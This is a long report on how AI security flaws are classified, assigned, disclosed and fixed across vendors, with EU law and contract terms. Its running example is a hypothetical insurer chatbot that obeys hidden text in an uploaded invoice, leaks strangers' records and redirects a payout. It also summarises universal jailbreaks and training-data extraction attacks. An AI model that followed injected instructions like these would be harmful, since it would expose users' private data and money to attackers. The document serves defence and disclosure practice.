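**OpenAI.** Piao and colleagues placed OpenAI among the eight vendors with a separate, unpaid channel for AI flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI added a public programme with rewards, the Safety Bug Bounty. It now accepts prompt injections that take over a user's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The threshold saves staff from chasing rare failures, but it is high. An attack that succeeded as often as the insurer's invoice would not qualify, even though it would expose two users in every five.

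OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons. It may also reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition makes acceptance depend on how practical the flaw is to fix, whatever its cause.

**Anthropic.** Researchers can email Anthropic about the jailbreaks that its main bounty excludes, and a second bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays for some of them. It seeks universal jailbreaks, which get past the classifiers that guard Anthropic's models and reliably produce forbidden answers whatever the question. This focus largely avoids Google's problem of many near-duplicates, because a technique that works on nearly every question is rarer and more dangerous than one that works on a single question. Anthropic had already begun to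 accept reports of universal jailbreaks in May 2025, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

In 2026 Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to rate jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) lists four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how many kinds of task it helps with, how easily it could be turned into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* argues that a common standard would help developers sort new findings and explain the risk to governments. Such a standard would also weaken one of the older reasons for excluding jailbreaks, that nobody can judge how much a particular one matters. Anthropic also planned a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with hacking.

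### CVE numbers and CWE classes

Public identifiers let vendors, customers and researchers refer to the same flaw by the same name. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which includes EchoLeak, has the same test for AI as for other products. Under the CVE Program's rules, a flaw in a product qualifies if someone can exploit it to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its data. A prompt injection that reveals a stranger's record meets this test, but a jailbreak that only produces rude text, or an image generator that stereotypes secretaries, usually doesn't.

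Large vendors often assign the CVE numbers for flaws in their own products. They can therefore decline to number a behaviour they consider intended, although the researcher can dispute the decision. Each number identifies a flaw in a product or in shared code, so a model's general tendency to obey hidden instructions does not fit the catalogue well. An email assistant that leaks data because of that tendency can have an entry.

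The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, classifies the mistakes that lead to such flaws. Several of its classes apply to a model's inputs and outputs.

| Class | Mistake | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427, improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting | The product builds a prompt in which the model can't distinguish outside text from the developer's instructions | The application adds the invoice's hidden text to the prompt |
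| CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output | The product doesn't adequately check what the model produces | The application runs a query for the wrong customer because the model requested it |
| CWE-1039, inadequate handling of adversarial input perturbations | An automated recognition system misreads an input that someone has subtly altered | An image model misjudges a doctored photograph of a damaged car |
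| CWE-862, missing authorization | The product doesn't check whether someone may have the data | The query function returns any policyholder's record |

The invoice leak fits CWE-862, CWE-1426 and CWE-1427, but not CWE-1039. Of the four classes, only CWE-862 would apply to software without a model. CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 describe mistakes in the product that uses the model, so an advisory that cites them will direct readers to the application even if the model's training also contributed. The flaw in the insurer's chatbot may never receive a CVE number, because the software company built the chatbot for a single customer. The tester can still list the CWE classes in the report to show the software company which checks are missing.

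## How is responsibility for remediation divided?

The tester's report shows which checks the chatbot lacks, but not which of the four companies has to add them. Most attempts to settle such questions are based on cloud computing, where suppliers and customers have divided security work for years.

### Shared responsibility in cloud computing

A company that runs software on its own premises is responsible for everything from the lock on the server room to the staff's passwords. When it moves to the cloud, the provider takes over some of this work, and how much depends on the type of service. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a training unit for customers, sets out the usual arrangements. With infrastructure as a service, the provider secures the building, the network hardware and the physical machines, and the customer looks after the operating system and everything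 that runs on it. With platform as a service, the provider also maintains the operating system. With software as a service, the provider runs the whole application. The customer is always responsible for its data, user accounts, devices and the settings it chooses.

This works because the pieces are mostly independent. A weak password doesn't affect the data centre's physical security, and each side can fix its own part without the other. ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI* recommends the cloud model as a "highly relevant blueprint" for AI. The comparison holds less well for a language model, whose behaviour depends on what the application puts in the prompt. The invoice leak was possible only because the model followed hidden text and the application let it read every record.

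### CoSAI's layers and roles

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) adapts the cloud model in far more detail, listing the accountable parties for each of its five layers.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable parties |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Rules for the industry, company policies, training of users | The organisation that uses the system |
| Information | Data, and who or what may use it | That organisation and the model provider |
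| Application | The product, its tools and its safety systems | The application developer and the provider of any agent framework |
| Platform | Running and fine-tuning the model, computing power | The platform provider and the model provider |
| Model | Training data, development, known weaknesses | The model provider |

CoSAI lists eight roles across these layers: the model provider, the platform provider, the application developer, the company that serves the model, the provider of agent frameworks, the supplier of data, the people who govern the system and the people who use it.

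CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have "exactly one accountable party", because two owners can each wait for the other to act. The accountable party answers for the component, whoever does the work on it. In training users, for example, the organisation is accountable and the application developer is responsible for doing much of the work. Three of the five layers have two accountable parties, which is consistent with the rule because a layer contains many components. Accountability therefore still has to be assigned for each component within a layer.

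The division shifts with the kind of service, as it does in the cloud.

| Task | Finished service | Managed platform | Self-hosting on rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying data and setting usage rules | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Designing the application and its safety systems | Provider | Customer | Customer |
| Serving the model, with basic guardrails | Provider | Provider | Customer |
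| Choosing and evaluating the model | Mostly the provider | Customer | Customer |
| Supplying computing power | Provider | Provider | Provider |

The insurer's chatbot fits two of these columns, because the insurer buys a finished service from the software company, which builds it on a managed platform. "Customer" means the insurer in one contract and the software company in the other, so the companies have to apply the table twice. CoSAI's own summary table is harder to use than the detailed lists behind it. For self-hosting, it marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", although its legend defines the first term as the customer being fully accountable and the second as ownership by the provider.

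Accountability also shifts as an agent gains independence. CoSAI uses six levels, adapted from those for self-driving cars. At levels 0 and 1, a person starts each action, and the user or the organisation is accountable. At levels 2 and 3, the agent carries out approved plans or works under supervision, and the application developer is accountable. At levels 4 and 5, people only handle exceptions or review the results afterwards, and the developer and the provider of the agent framework have "shared accountability". CoSAI thus drops the rule of having one accountable party for the most autonomous agents, even though they most need an owner who can act quickly. To partly make up for this, it recommends that organisations put accountability for fully autonomous agents in the contract, and it requires a test of the off switch every month or after each deployment.

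The lower levels don't suit a public chatbot either. A policyholder who uploads an invoice and asks about her claim has started the action, but nobody would hold her accountable for what the hidden text made the chatbot do. CoSAI seems to have been thinking of users who work for the organisation that set the system up.

### One chatbot, four accountable parties

CoSAI's worked example closely resembles the invoice leak. A prompt injection gets past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. Each party is responsible for something different.

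| Party | What it answers for | Equivalent in the insurer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documentation of known weaknesses | The model obeyed the invoice in 40 of 100 trials |
| Platform provider | Isolation between cloud customers, which limits how far the damage spreads | The test found no fault |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input checks and data access controls | The query function returned any policyholder's record |
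| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach, and incident procedures | The insurer connected all its customer records |

This is consistent with the one-party rule if "component" means a control. Nobody is accountable for the leak as a whole, and CoSAI doesn't intend anyone to be. It wants the companies to ask "which layer's controls failed, and who owns remediation for each" instead of whose fault the leak was. That question is better after an incident because it lets several repairs begin at once.

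But two of the assignments nearly overlap. The software company, as application developer, is responsible for data access controls, while the insurer, as deploying organisation, is responsible for deciding which data the chatbot may reach. If the chatbot's account could read every record, the software company could say that the insurer had granted the access, and the insurer could say that the software company should have restricted it. The companies can separate the two duties by making the insurer responsible for the written rule (one customer, one record) and the software company responsible for the code that enforces it.

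Holding the model provider accountable for a model's susceptibility to attack may amount to very little, because no one knows how to remove it. Documenting the weakness is a real duty, because the provider controls whether to publish it.

For details of the example, CoSAI refers readers to an appendix that lists who is responsible for the condition of each part of the prompt.

| Part of the prompt | Self-hosting | Platform | Finished service |
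|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Standing instructions | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Prompts that call tools | Customer | Agent framework provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

CoSAI says that the example has two points of responsibility for prompt injection, but the table doesn't mark them. They are presumably the user's input and the retrieved documents, since outside text enters through both. The invoice could count as either, because a policyholder uploads it and the application then adds it to the prompt. The customer is responsible for user input under every arrangement, but responsibility for retrieved documents on a managed platform is "shared". The one-party rule therefore holds for the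 four controls in the example but not for the text that carried the attack.

### Who owns a filter?

Responsibility for filters is even harder to assign. CoSAI gives filtering duties to both the model provider and the application developer, and it also expects the company that serves the model to check its outputs. Any of the three could be responsible for a filter that stops the chatbot from printing a stranger's policy number.

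Assigning responsibility for filters by type causes the trouble, because a chatbot may have three filters that all inspect outgoing text but are run by three companies for different purposes. It makes more sense to list each filter separately and make the company that can change its settings accountable for it. In the insurer's case, the AI company would be accountable for the filter that blocks requests for weapons, and the software company for the one that looks for policy numbers. The list would also reveal any filter that nobody is running because everyone assumed somebody else was.

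### Microsoft's and the Cloud Security Alliance's models

Microsoft uses three layers (platform, application and usage) and a simpler principle, that whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. Its model is clearer than CoSAI's about filters because it expects two safety systems. One protects the platform by screening what goes into and comes out of the AI model. The other protects the application by inspecting its exchanges with plugins and data sources and the content it adds to the prompt. Both systems would need to deal with hidden text in an invoice, but the software company is responsible for checking what the application adds.

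Microsoft's training unit divides responsibility for prompt injection less evenly. It lists prompt injection among the risks that customers need to address through input validation, access controls and monitoring, and the list covers finished services such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Those measures could not fully address EchoLeak, because customers could restrict which files Copilot read, but only Microsoft could repair the link filter and the browser rule that let the data out.

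Manral (2023) proposed an early model in *Generative AI*, published on the website of the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance. It divides responsibility between only two parties, the provider of an AI service and the company that uses it. The models differ most over finished services.

| Model | Finished service | Managed platform | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | The provider filters content and builds the safety systems | The platform supplies basic guardrails, the customer builds the application's own | The customer supplies all guardrails |
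| Microsoft | The provider builds in safety systems, the customer still has to address prompt injection | Both have a safety system | Whoever performs the task, so mostly the customer |
| Manral | The user is responsible for much of the prompt filtering | Both supply some prompt controls | The user supplies all prompt filtering |

CoSAI's division is the most sensible for finished services, since a customer can hardly filter prompts inside a product whose code it can't change. Manral presented his model as an attempt to create early terminology and asked for comments, so it shouldn't carry much weight three years later.

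Companies that sell AI have an interest in how these frameworks divide responsibility. Microsoft wrote its own, and CoSAI's founding members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. CoSAI nevertheless made model providers accountable for their models' susceptibility to prompt injection, which suggests its document wasn't written purely to protect them. Responsibility may be harder to divide for agents. According to SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, Microsoft's position on its Agent 365 product is that Microsoft supplies monitoring and policy enforcement while the customer is responsible for the outcome of its agents' actions. SoftwareOne finds this reasonable but warns customers not to accept it as settled.

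### Flaws that nobody can patch

These ways of dividing responsibility rely on the accountable party being able to repair its component, but Sinha and colleagues point out that many AI flaws have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool classifiers, but they have made little progress towards classifiers that resist them. By contrast, a small change to the code often fixes an ordinary software vulnerability.

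The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks, poses a problem similar to Spectre. It is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Network operators patch particular exploits where they can, make attacks harder to carry out and put several defences around the weak point. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. They also want red teams to treat an unpatchable flaw as a class and each occurrence in a product as a separate vulnerability, much like CWE classes and CVE entries.

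Under this approach, the insurer would open one entry for the class, "the model obeys text in uploaded documents", and separate entries for the leaked record and the redirected payout. The software company can close the separate entries. The class entry stays open so that whoever adds a new tool to the chatbot knows that hidden text may cause the model to misuse it. Without the class entry, the company might fix the leak, consider the problem solved and later connect the chatbot to the payment system.

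A class that never closes can become a place to put problems that nobody intends to work on, so its entry should have an owner, a current success rate and a date for the next review. Sinha and colleagues doubt that companies will do all this unprompted. They suggest that regulation or incentives may be necessary, and that now is a good time for them because AI systems, unlike the internet, aren't yet locked into insecure designs.

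Prompt injection may be the most important of these classes. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, sets out the centre's reasoning in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He published the article because he saw security specialists mistake prompt injection for a relative of SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has nothing equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

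He therefore concludes that developers should be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection and of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. They should rely mainly on safeguards that work without a language model and limit what the system can do. He adds that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be better off not using a language model for that purpose.

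### Why the work falls on the application

A compensating control is a measure in one layer of a system that limits the harm from an unfixable flaw in another. For prompt injection, the control usually sits in the application. The AI company doesn't know which policyholder is logged in or which record belongs to her, so it couldn't enforce the insurer's rule even with a much better model. The software company can enforce it with a few lines of code that give the same answer every time.

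David C recommends a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A repair garage has no right to read policyholders' records or change their bank details, so a chatbot that has just read the garage's invoice shouldn't be able to either. The rule is stricter than limiting the chatbot to the logged-in customer's record, which would stop the leak but not the redirected payout. The rule also makes the chatbot less useful, because it could no longer read an invoice and look up the claim in the same step. The software company could get round this by having one restricted step extract the amount and date from the invoice and pass on only those two values.

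Critics can fairly object that this leaves model providers with too little responsibility. The provider sells the component with the weakness, and every developer who buys it has to build the same defences. Many of these developers are small firms, and some will build the defences badly. The provider also has less reason to spend money on reducing a weakness if its customers bear the cost. The security company that complained about vendors taking responsibility only for the model made a similar argument, as did OX Security in its dispute with Anthropic.

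The objection is right about incentives, but the application still needs its controls. Even if the AI company halved the success rate to 20%, the insurer's records would be unsafe without an access check. The objection does show that "unpatchable" is a poor reason for a provider to do nothing. The large differences between leading models in the public competition mentioned earlier suggest that providers can greatly reduce the weakness, although they can't remove it.

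A model provider can therefore owe its customers measures short of a complete fix, such as publishing how often its models follow injected instructions, showing that this rate isn't getting worse, and warning customers before it replaces a model. CoSAI's minimum evidence from model providers already includes model documentation and red-team results.

### What EU law assigns

None of these frameworks is binding. CoSAI expressly leaves liability, enforcement and the obligation to repair to regulation and contracts. The EU has the most developed rules, though several don't apply yet.

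| Rule | Who has the duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25 | Providers of high-risk systems, their suppliers, and companies that turn a system into a high-risk one | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
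| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, repair and most other duties | The same manufacturers | 11 December 2027 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Mainly manufacturers of products and components, including software | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The dates from which Articles 25 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply have changed. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III would have applied from 2 August 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

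In insurance, Annex III covers systems that assess risks or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that answers questions about repair claims. If the insurer later used the chatbot to set health premiums, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, because under Article 25 any company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Article 25*, a consolidated text that marks the Omnibus's changes, would then require the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one, so cautious software companies will probably put such a clause in every contract.

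The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help they will give. The amended text expressly includes suppliers of AI models. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. This is the closest the Act comes to making an AI company help with somebody else's product, but it requires only an agreement about help, not a repair. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. The insurer's chain is an example. The Act treats any company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name as a provider, so an insurer that commissions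 a high-risk chatbot and runs it under its own brand could be both provider and deployer.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system (the deployer) must monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system, even if the supplier hasn't accepted responsibility. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law.

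Only Article 55 of the EU AI Act already binds the companies that train the most capable models. They must carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure. According to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain". A leak from one insurer doesn't meet that definition, but a tendency to obey hidden text might if thousands of products inherit it from one model. If it did, the AI company would have to reduce the risk even if no customer had the bargaining power to insist.

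The Cyber Resilience Act deals more directly with flaws in other people's components. Under Article 13, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, must report it to the component's maintainer and deal with it in its own product. The manufacturer must also share any fix it has written with the maintainer. A company that found the ShadowMQ flaw in its product's copy of vLLM could not simply wait for vLLM's developers to fix it.

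Manufacturers must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available. This duty applies only when a malicious actor exploits the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, so the insurer's authorised test wouldn't trigger it. The chatbot may also fall outside the Act, because the Act covers products such as phone apps, together with the remote processing they depend on, but generally not services that people use only through a website.

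The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product however the supplier delivers it. If a defective component makes a product defective, the makers of both can be liable, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the software was safe when sold if the defect results from a missing security update within the manufacturer's control. The harm covered includes injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of private data, but a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself.

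Data protection law therefore matters more than any of these rules for the invoice leak. If the live chatbot disclosed a policyholder's record, the General Data Protection Regulation would generally require the insurer to notify the regulator within 72 hours, and the policyholder could seek compensation.

### What a contract can move

Companies can divide work and costs among themselves largely as they like, but they have much less freedom to change what they owe to regulators and injured people.

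| Duty | Can a contract move it? |
|---|---|
| Building and paying for a repair | Yes |
| Provider's duties, when a company puts its name on an existing high-risk system | Article 25 allows for contracts that allocate them otherwise |
| Deployer's duty to monitor, inform and suspend | The work can move, the duty stays |
| Manufacturer's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities | The work can move, the duty stays |
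| Insurer's duty to notify a data breach | The work can move, the duty stays |
| Liability to a person injured by a defective product | No, but companies can agree who reimburses whom |

An unofficial website, agentliability-eu.pages.dev, claims that none of a deployer's duties are "delegable through contract". Article 26 does not say this, but comparing it with Article 25 supports the claim, because only Article 25 mentions contracts that allocate duties differently. The insurer could pay the software company to store logs and watch for alerts. If the software company failed, a regulator would still hold the insurer responsible, and the insurer could then try to recover its losses.

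### The insurer's fixes

The insurer can now assign the repairs. The dates below are illustrative and follow the tester's full report of 27 November 2026.

| Control | Accountable party | Deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written list of the records and fields that the chatbot may reach | Insurer | 1 December 2026 | Signed list, with a reason for each field |
| Query function returns only the logged-in customer's record | Software company | 4 December 2026 | Direct requests for every other invented policyholder's record, all refused |
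| New bank details take effect only after confirmation outside the chat | Insurer | 11 December 2026 | Payment system's log of unconfirmed changes, all blocked |
| Removal of invisible text from uploads | Software company | 18 December 2026 | Sample files before and after processing |
| Alerts when the query function refuses repeated requests | Software company | 18 December 2026 | Record of a drill, with the time taken to respond |
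| Isolation from other cloud customers | Cloud company | 18 December 2026 | Independent audit report and summary of the latest penetration test |
| Documentation of how often the model obeys text in documents | AI company | 29 January 2027 | Updated model documentation, with results on the tester's prompts |
| Decision on the remaining risk | Insurer | Before launch, then every quarter | Chief risk officer's signature and the current success rate |

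The insurer is responsible for confirming bank details because it runs the payment system, where the check will work whatever the chatbot does. The alerts follow David C's advice to watch for failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. The chatbot shouldn't launch until the software company has restricted the query function and the insurer has protected the payments. It can launch before the AI company's deadline because neither control depends on the model.

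A table like this is only a plan until the companies sign it. The insurer's contract with the software company could contain these clauses:

1. **One accountable party.** The table forms part of the contract. Each party answers for its controls even if a subcontractor does the work.
2. **Stopping harm first.** If a flaw exposes personal data, the party that can stop the exposure fastest does so within 24 hours, by switching off a function if necessary. The parties settle who pays afterwards.
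3. **Repair deadlines.** The accountable party repairs a serious flaw within five working days and any other flaw within 30 days.
4. **Flaws without a repair.** If a flaw can't be removed at its source, the software company proposes a compensating control within ten working days. The flaw stays on a shared list, with an owner and a quarterly measurement.
5. **Suppliers.** The software company reports flaws in the model or platform to the supplier within two working days. It still answers to the insurer for the chatbot's controls if the supplier refuses to act.
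6. **Changes.** The software company gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, or as much notice as its own supplier gives. It tells the insurer at once about any unannounced change.
7. **Evidence.** Each party supplies the evidence in the table and keeps relevant logs for at least six months. The insurer may have any repair tested again.
8. **Consequences.** A missed deadline reduces the software company's fee. After two missed deadlines for the same serious flaw, the insurer may end the contract.
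9. **Legal duties.** Nothing in the contract limits what a party owes to regulators or injured people. Each party reimburses the other for losses caused by its own controls.

The second clause keeps an argument about blame from delaying the repair, and the fourth prevents either company from treating "unpatchable" as a reason to do nothing more. The fifth is likely to be the hardest to negotiate because the software company has to satisfy a demanding customer while buying from a supplier with standard terms. Under an agreement like OpenAI's, which protects each side from claims for indirect losses, the software company might owe the insurer more than it could recover from the AI company. It could look for a provider that publishes its injection rates and gives notice of changes, buy insurance for the difference, or charge the insurer more.

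## How are findings reported, fixed and retested when several parties are involved?

Suppose the tester discovers the invoice leak on 4 November 2026, the third day of the insurer's test. Under the rules of engagement, the tester must telephone the insurer within an hour. Under the draft contract, the software company then has two working days to tell the AI company that its model follows instructions in uploaded documents. By 6 November three companies know about the flaw, and any of them could delay the repair or disclose the details.

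| Step | Who acts | If another party refuses or doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence record | The tester | The tester lists any missing logs as a gap |
| Severity | The insurer, on the tester's proposal | The insurer's rating still governs its own repairs |
| Choice of recipients | The insurer and the software company | They try a second contact, then a coordinator |
| Embargo | All recipients agree on one publication date | The date stands |
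| Fix | The accountable party for each control | Another party adds a compensating control |
| Retest | The tester, then people new to the case | The finding stays open |
| Publication | The insurer and the tester | They publish without that party's comments |

The recipients may rate the same finding differently. The insurer would call it critical, because anyone with a customer account could read a stranger's medical claim. The AI company might rate it lower, because a model that obeys hidden text does little harm in an application with no access to private data. The tester can avoid an argument by separately reporting how often the model obeyed the hidden text and how often a record leaked, so that each company can rate the part it controls.

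### What the recipients need to know

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. People who find flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on.

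Developers told the researchers that they need to know which model and version was involved, how the user accessed it and where the user was. The access route matters because people can reach the same model through the developer's website, its programming interface or another company's product. Location matters because local law may impose duties on the developer. Most forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to free text. Some developers also wanted a way to identify the session, to help them find their logs of the attack.

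The insurer's tester can supply all of this from the appendix that records the configuration. The AI company also needs the full prompt, the number of trials and the scoring rule, but not the insurer's database design. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or soon will, since that affects how urgently they must act. Only two forms had a field for this, Google's and the one from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies handle software flaws.

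Some evidence, such as sexual images of children, should never go into a report. Possessing or sending these images can be a crime, even for researchers and even when a model generated them. Few of the 12 systems had any guidance on this.

### One report for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, in response. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual material about children. A "yes" to the third ends the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which fields appear next. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

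The reporter can download the finished report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and flaw databases. FLARE-AI then sends the report to each one through an automated connection or official email address. Because the report is machine-readable, tagging a model adds its developer to the suggested recipients, and a program can rearrange the fields to suit each recipient. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so it doesn't build up a central store of unfixed flaws that someone could steal.

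There is little evidence so far that people rely on FLARE-AI for real disclosures. Longpre and colleagues describe a public demo and commitments from several organisations to connect to it. Security researchers tried prototypes by filing reports about real flaws they had found earlier. But the paper gives no count of reports sent or flaws fixed, and it leaves to future research whether the system increases reporting or speeds up responses.

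The insurer could use FLARE-AI to send its report about the model to the AI company, but the software company would probably not be on the list of recipients because it built the chatbot for one customer. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the handling of flaws that pass from one supplier to another needs further work. The insurer should leave public databases off the list of recipients until the embargo ends.

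### Embargoes and coordinators

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and agrees with the recipient when to make it public. Agreeing on a date is harder with several recipients, because one company's fix can show attackers where to look in another's product. For example, when Meta replaced the unsafe code behind the ShadowMQ flaw in October 2024, several other projects still contained nearly the same lines. The recipients should agree on a common publication date before anyone sends them the details.

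A coordinator is a third party that identifies the affected companies, passes on the report and tries to keep everyone to one timetable. CERT/CC, based at Carnegie Mellon University, does this for ordinary software and has begun to handle AI flaws. It accepts reports, including anonymous ones, about any company's products. Vultron, also from Carnegie Mellon, is a protocol for tracking cases that involve several vendors, since one may have finished its repair before another has confirmed the flaw. A coordinator can't order a company to fix a flaw, but the company may take its message more seriously than an email from a stranger. Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew about such organisations.

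The insurer doesn't need a coordinator for the missing access check, which only the software company can repair. It might want one for the model's behaviour, either because that behaviour could affect thousands of other products or because the AI company ignores the report.

If the AI company declines to act, the insurer should ask why. If the company can't reproduce the attack, it may need better evidence, and the tester can offer to run the attack with its staff. If it considers the behaviour normal, it is unlikely to change its mind, so the insurer needs the software company's controls regardless. If the AI company doesn't answer, the software company can try another address and then a coordinator. The publication date shouldn't move, or a company could keep a flaw secret for ever by not replying.

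For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) followed this approach with four companies. On 9 September 2025 they told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that they had extracted long passages of copyrighted books from the companies' models. All except xAI acknowledged the report, according to the paper. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems, and the researchers went ahead and published. They don't name those systems, so customers can't tell from the paper whether their provider had fixed anything.

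By the end of November, Anthropic had stopped offering the affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet models in its chat interface. The paper doesn't attribute this to the report. Withdrawing a model stops people from attacking it there, but doesn't show that its successor is safer. To let readers judge the evidence without giving them copyrighted text, Ahmed and colleagues published full comparisons only for two public-domain books.

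### The training-data extraction case

On 11 July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered that a repetitive prompt could make the model behind ChatGPT abandon its task and reproduce text from its training data. They reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). OpenAI patched the attack. According to Sinha and colleagues, Google later released models with the same vulnerability, which better coordination might have prevented.

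The original research supports a weaker version of this. In 2023 the team knew of no other production model on which the attack worked. Nasr, Rando and colleagues later tried it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025).

| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the queries | $200 | $113 |
| Training material recovered | More than 10,000 examples | Text from 23 documents |

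Gemini stopped performing the task in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the tokens it then produced came from known training data. It had the same kind of weakness as ChatGPT but leaked far less. Both models may have leaked more than was measured, because the researchers could recognise only text that also appeared in their own collection of web data.

Google's ignorance can't fully explain what happened either. Some of its researchers knew about the attack, since seven of the ten people who wrote the 2023 paper were affiliated with Google DeepMind. The papers don't show whether those researchers told the people preparing Gemini for release, or whether those people tested for the attack. A company can therefore need coordination between its own teams as well as with its competitors. Sinha and several of her colleagues work at the institute that runs CERT/CC, so they know disclosure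 well but also have a stake in the argument for coordinators.

The case concerns models from 2023 and 2024 and doesn't show whether either company's current models have the weakness. Demand for better channels continues, however. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, ranked sharing threat and incident information second in importance among all the priorities for AI security. Three members of the team work for Irregular, the testing company, which could profit from some of the recommendations, though not obviously from this one.

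### Repair deadlines

The usual 90 days is a deadline for publishing a flaw. It pressures a company to fix the flaw, but 90 days would be too long for the fix itself if customers' records were exposed in the meantime. A stricter schedule might allow two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, which is reasonable for a change to code or access rights. The insurer's draft contract is stricter still, giving the software company five working days for a serious flaw.

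Retraining a model may not fit within any of these limits. The AI company has to collect examples of the attack, train the model on them, and check that it hasn't become worse at ordinary tasks or started to refuse harmless requests. Customers then need time to test their own products with the new version. The flaw may remain even after retraining. Sinha and colleagues point out that such flaws may need more coordination as well as more time, especially in openly released models. A developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

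A longer embargo also has risks, as the 2023 case shows. Other researchers found the underlying trick independently in early August, and at least one posted it publicly, weeks before OpenAI received the report. According to Nasr and colleagues, these people hadn't realised that the strange output was training data, but a criminal might have. Secrecy also prevents other developers from protecting their products, which they could often do without waiting for a better model.

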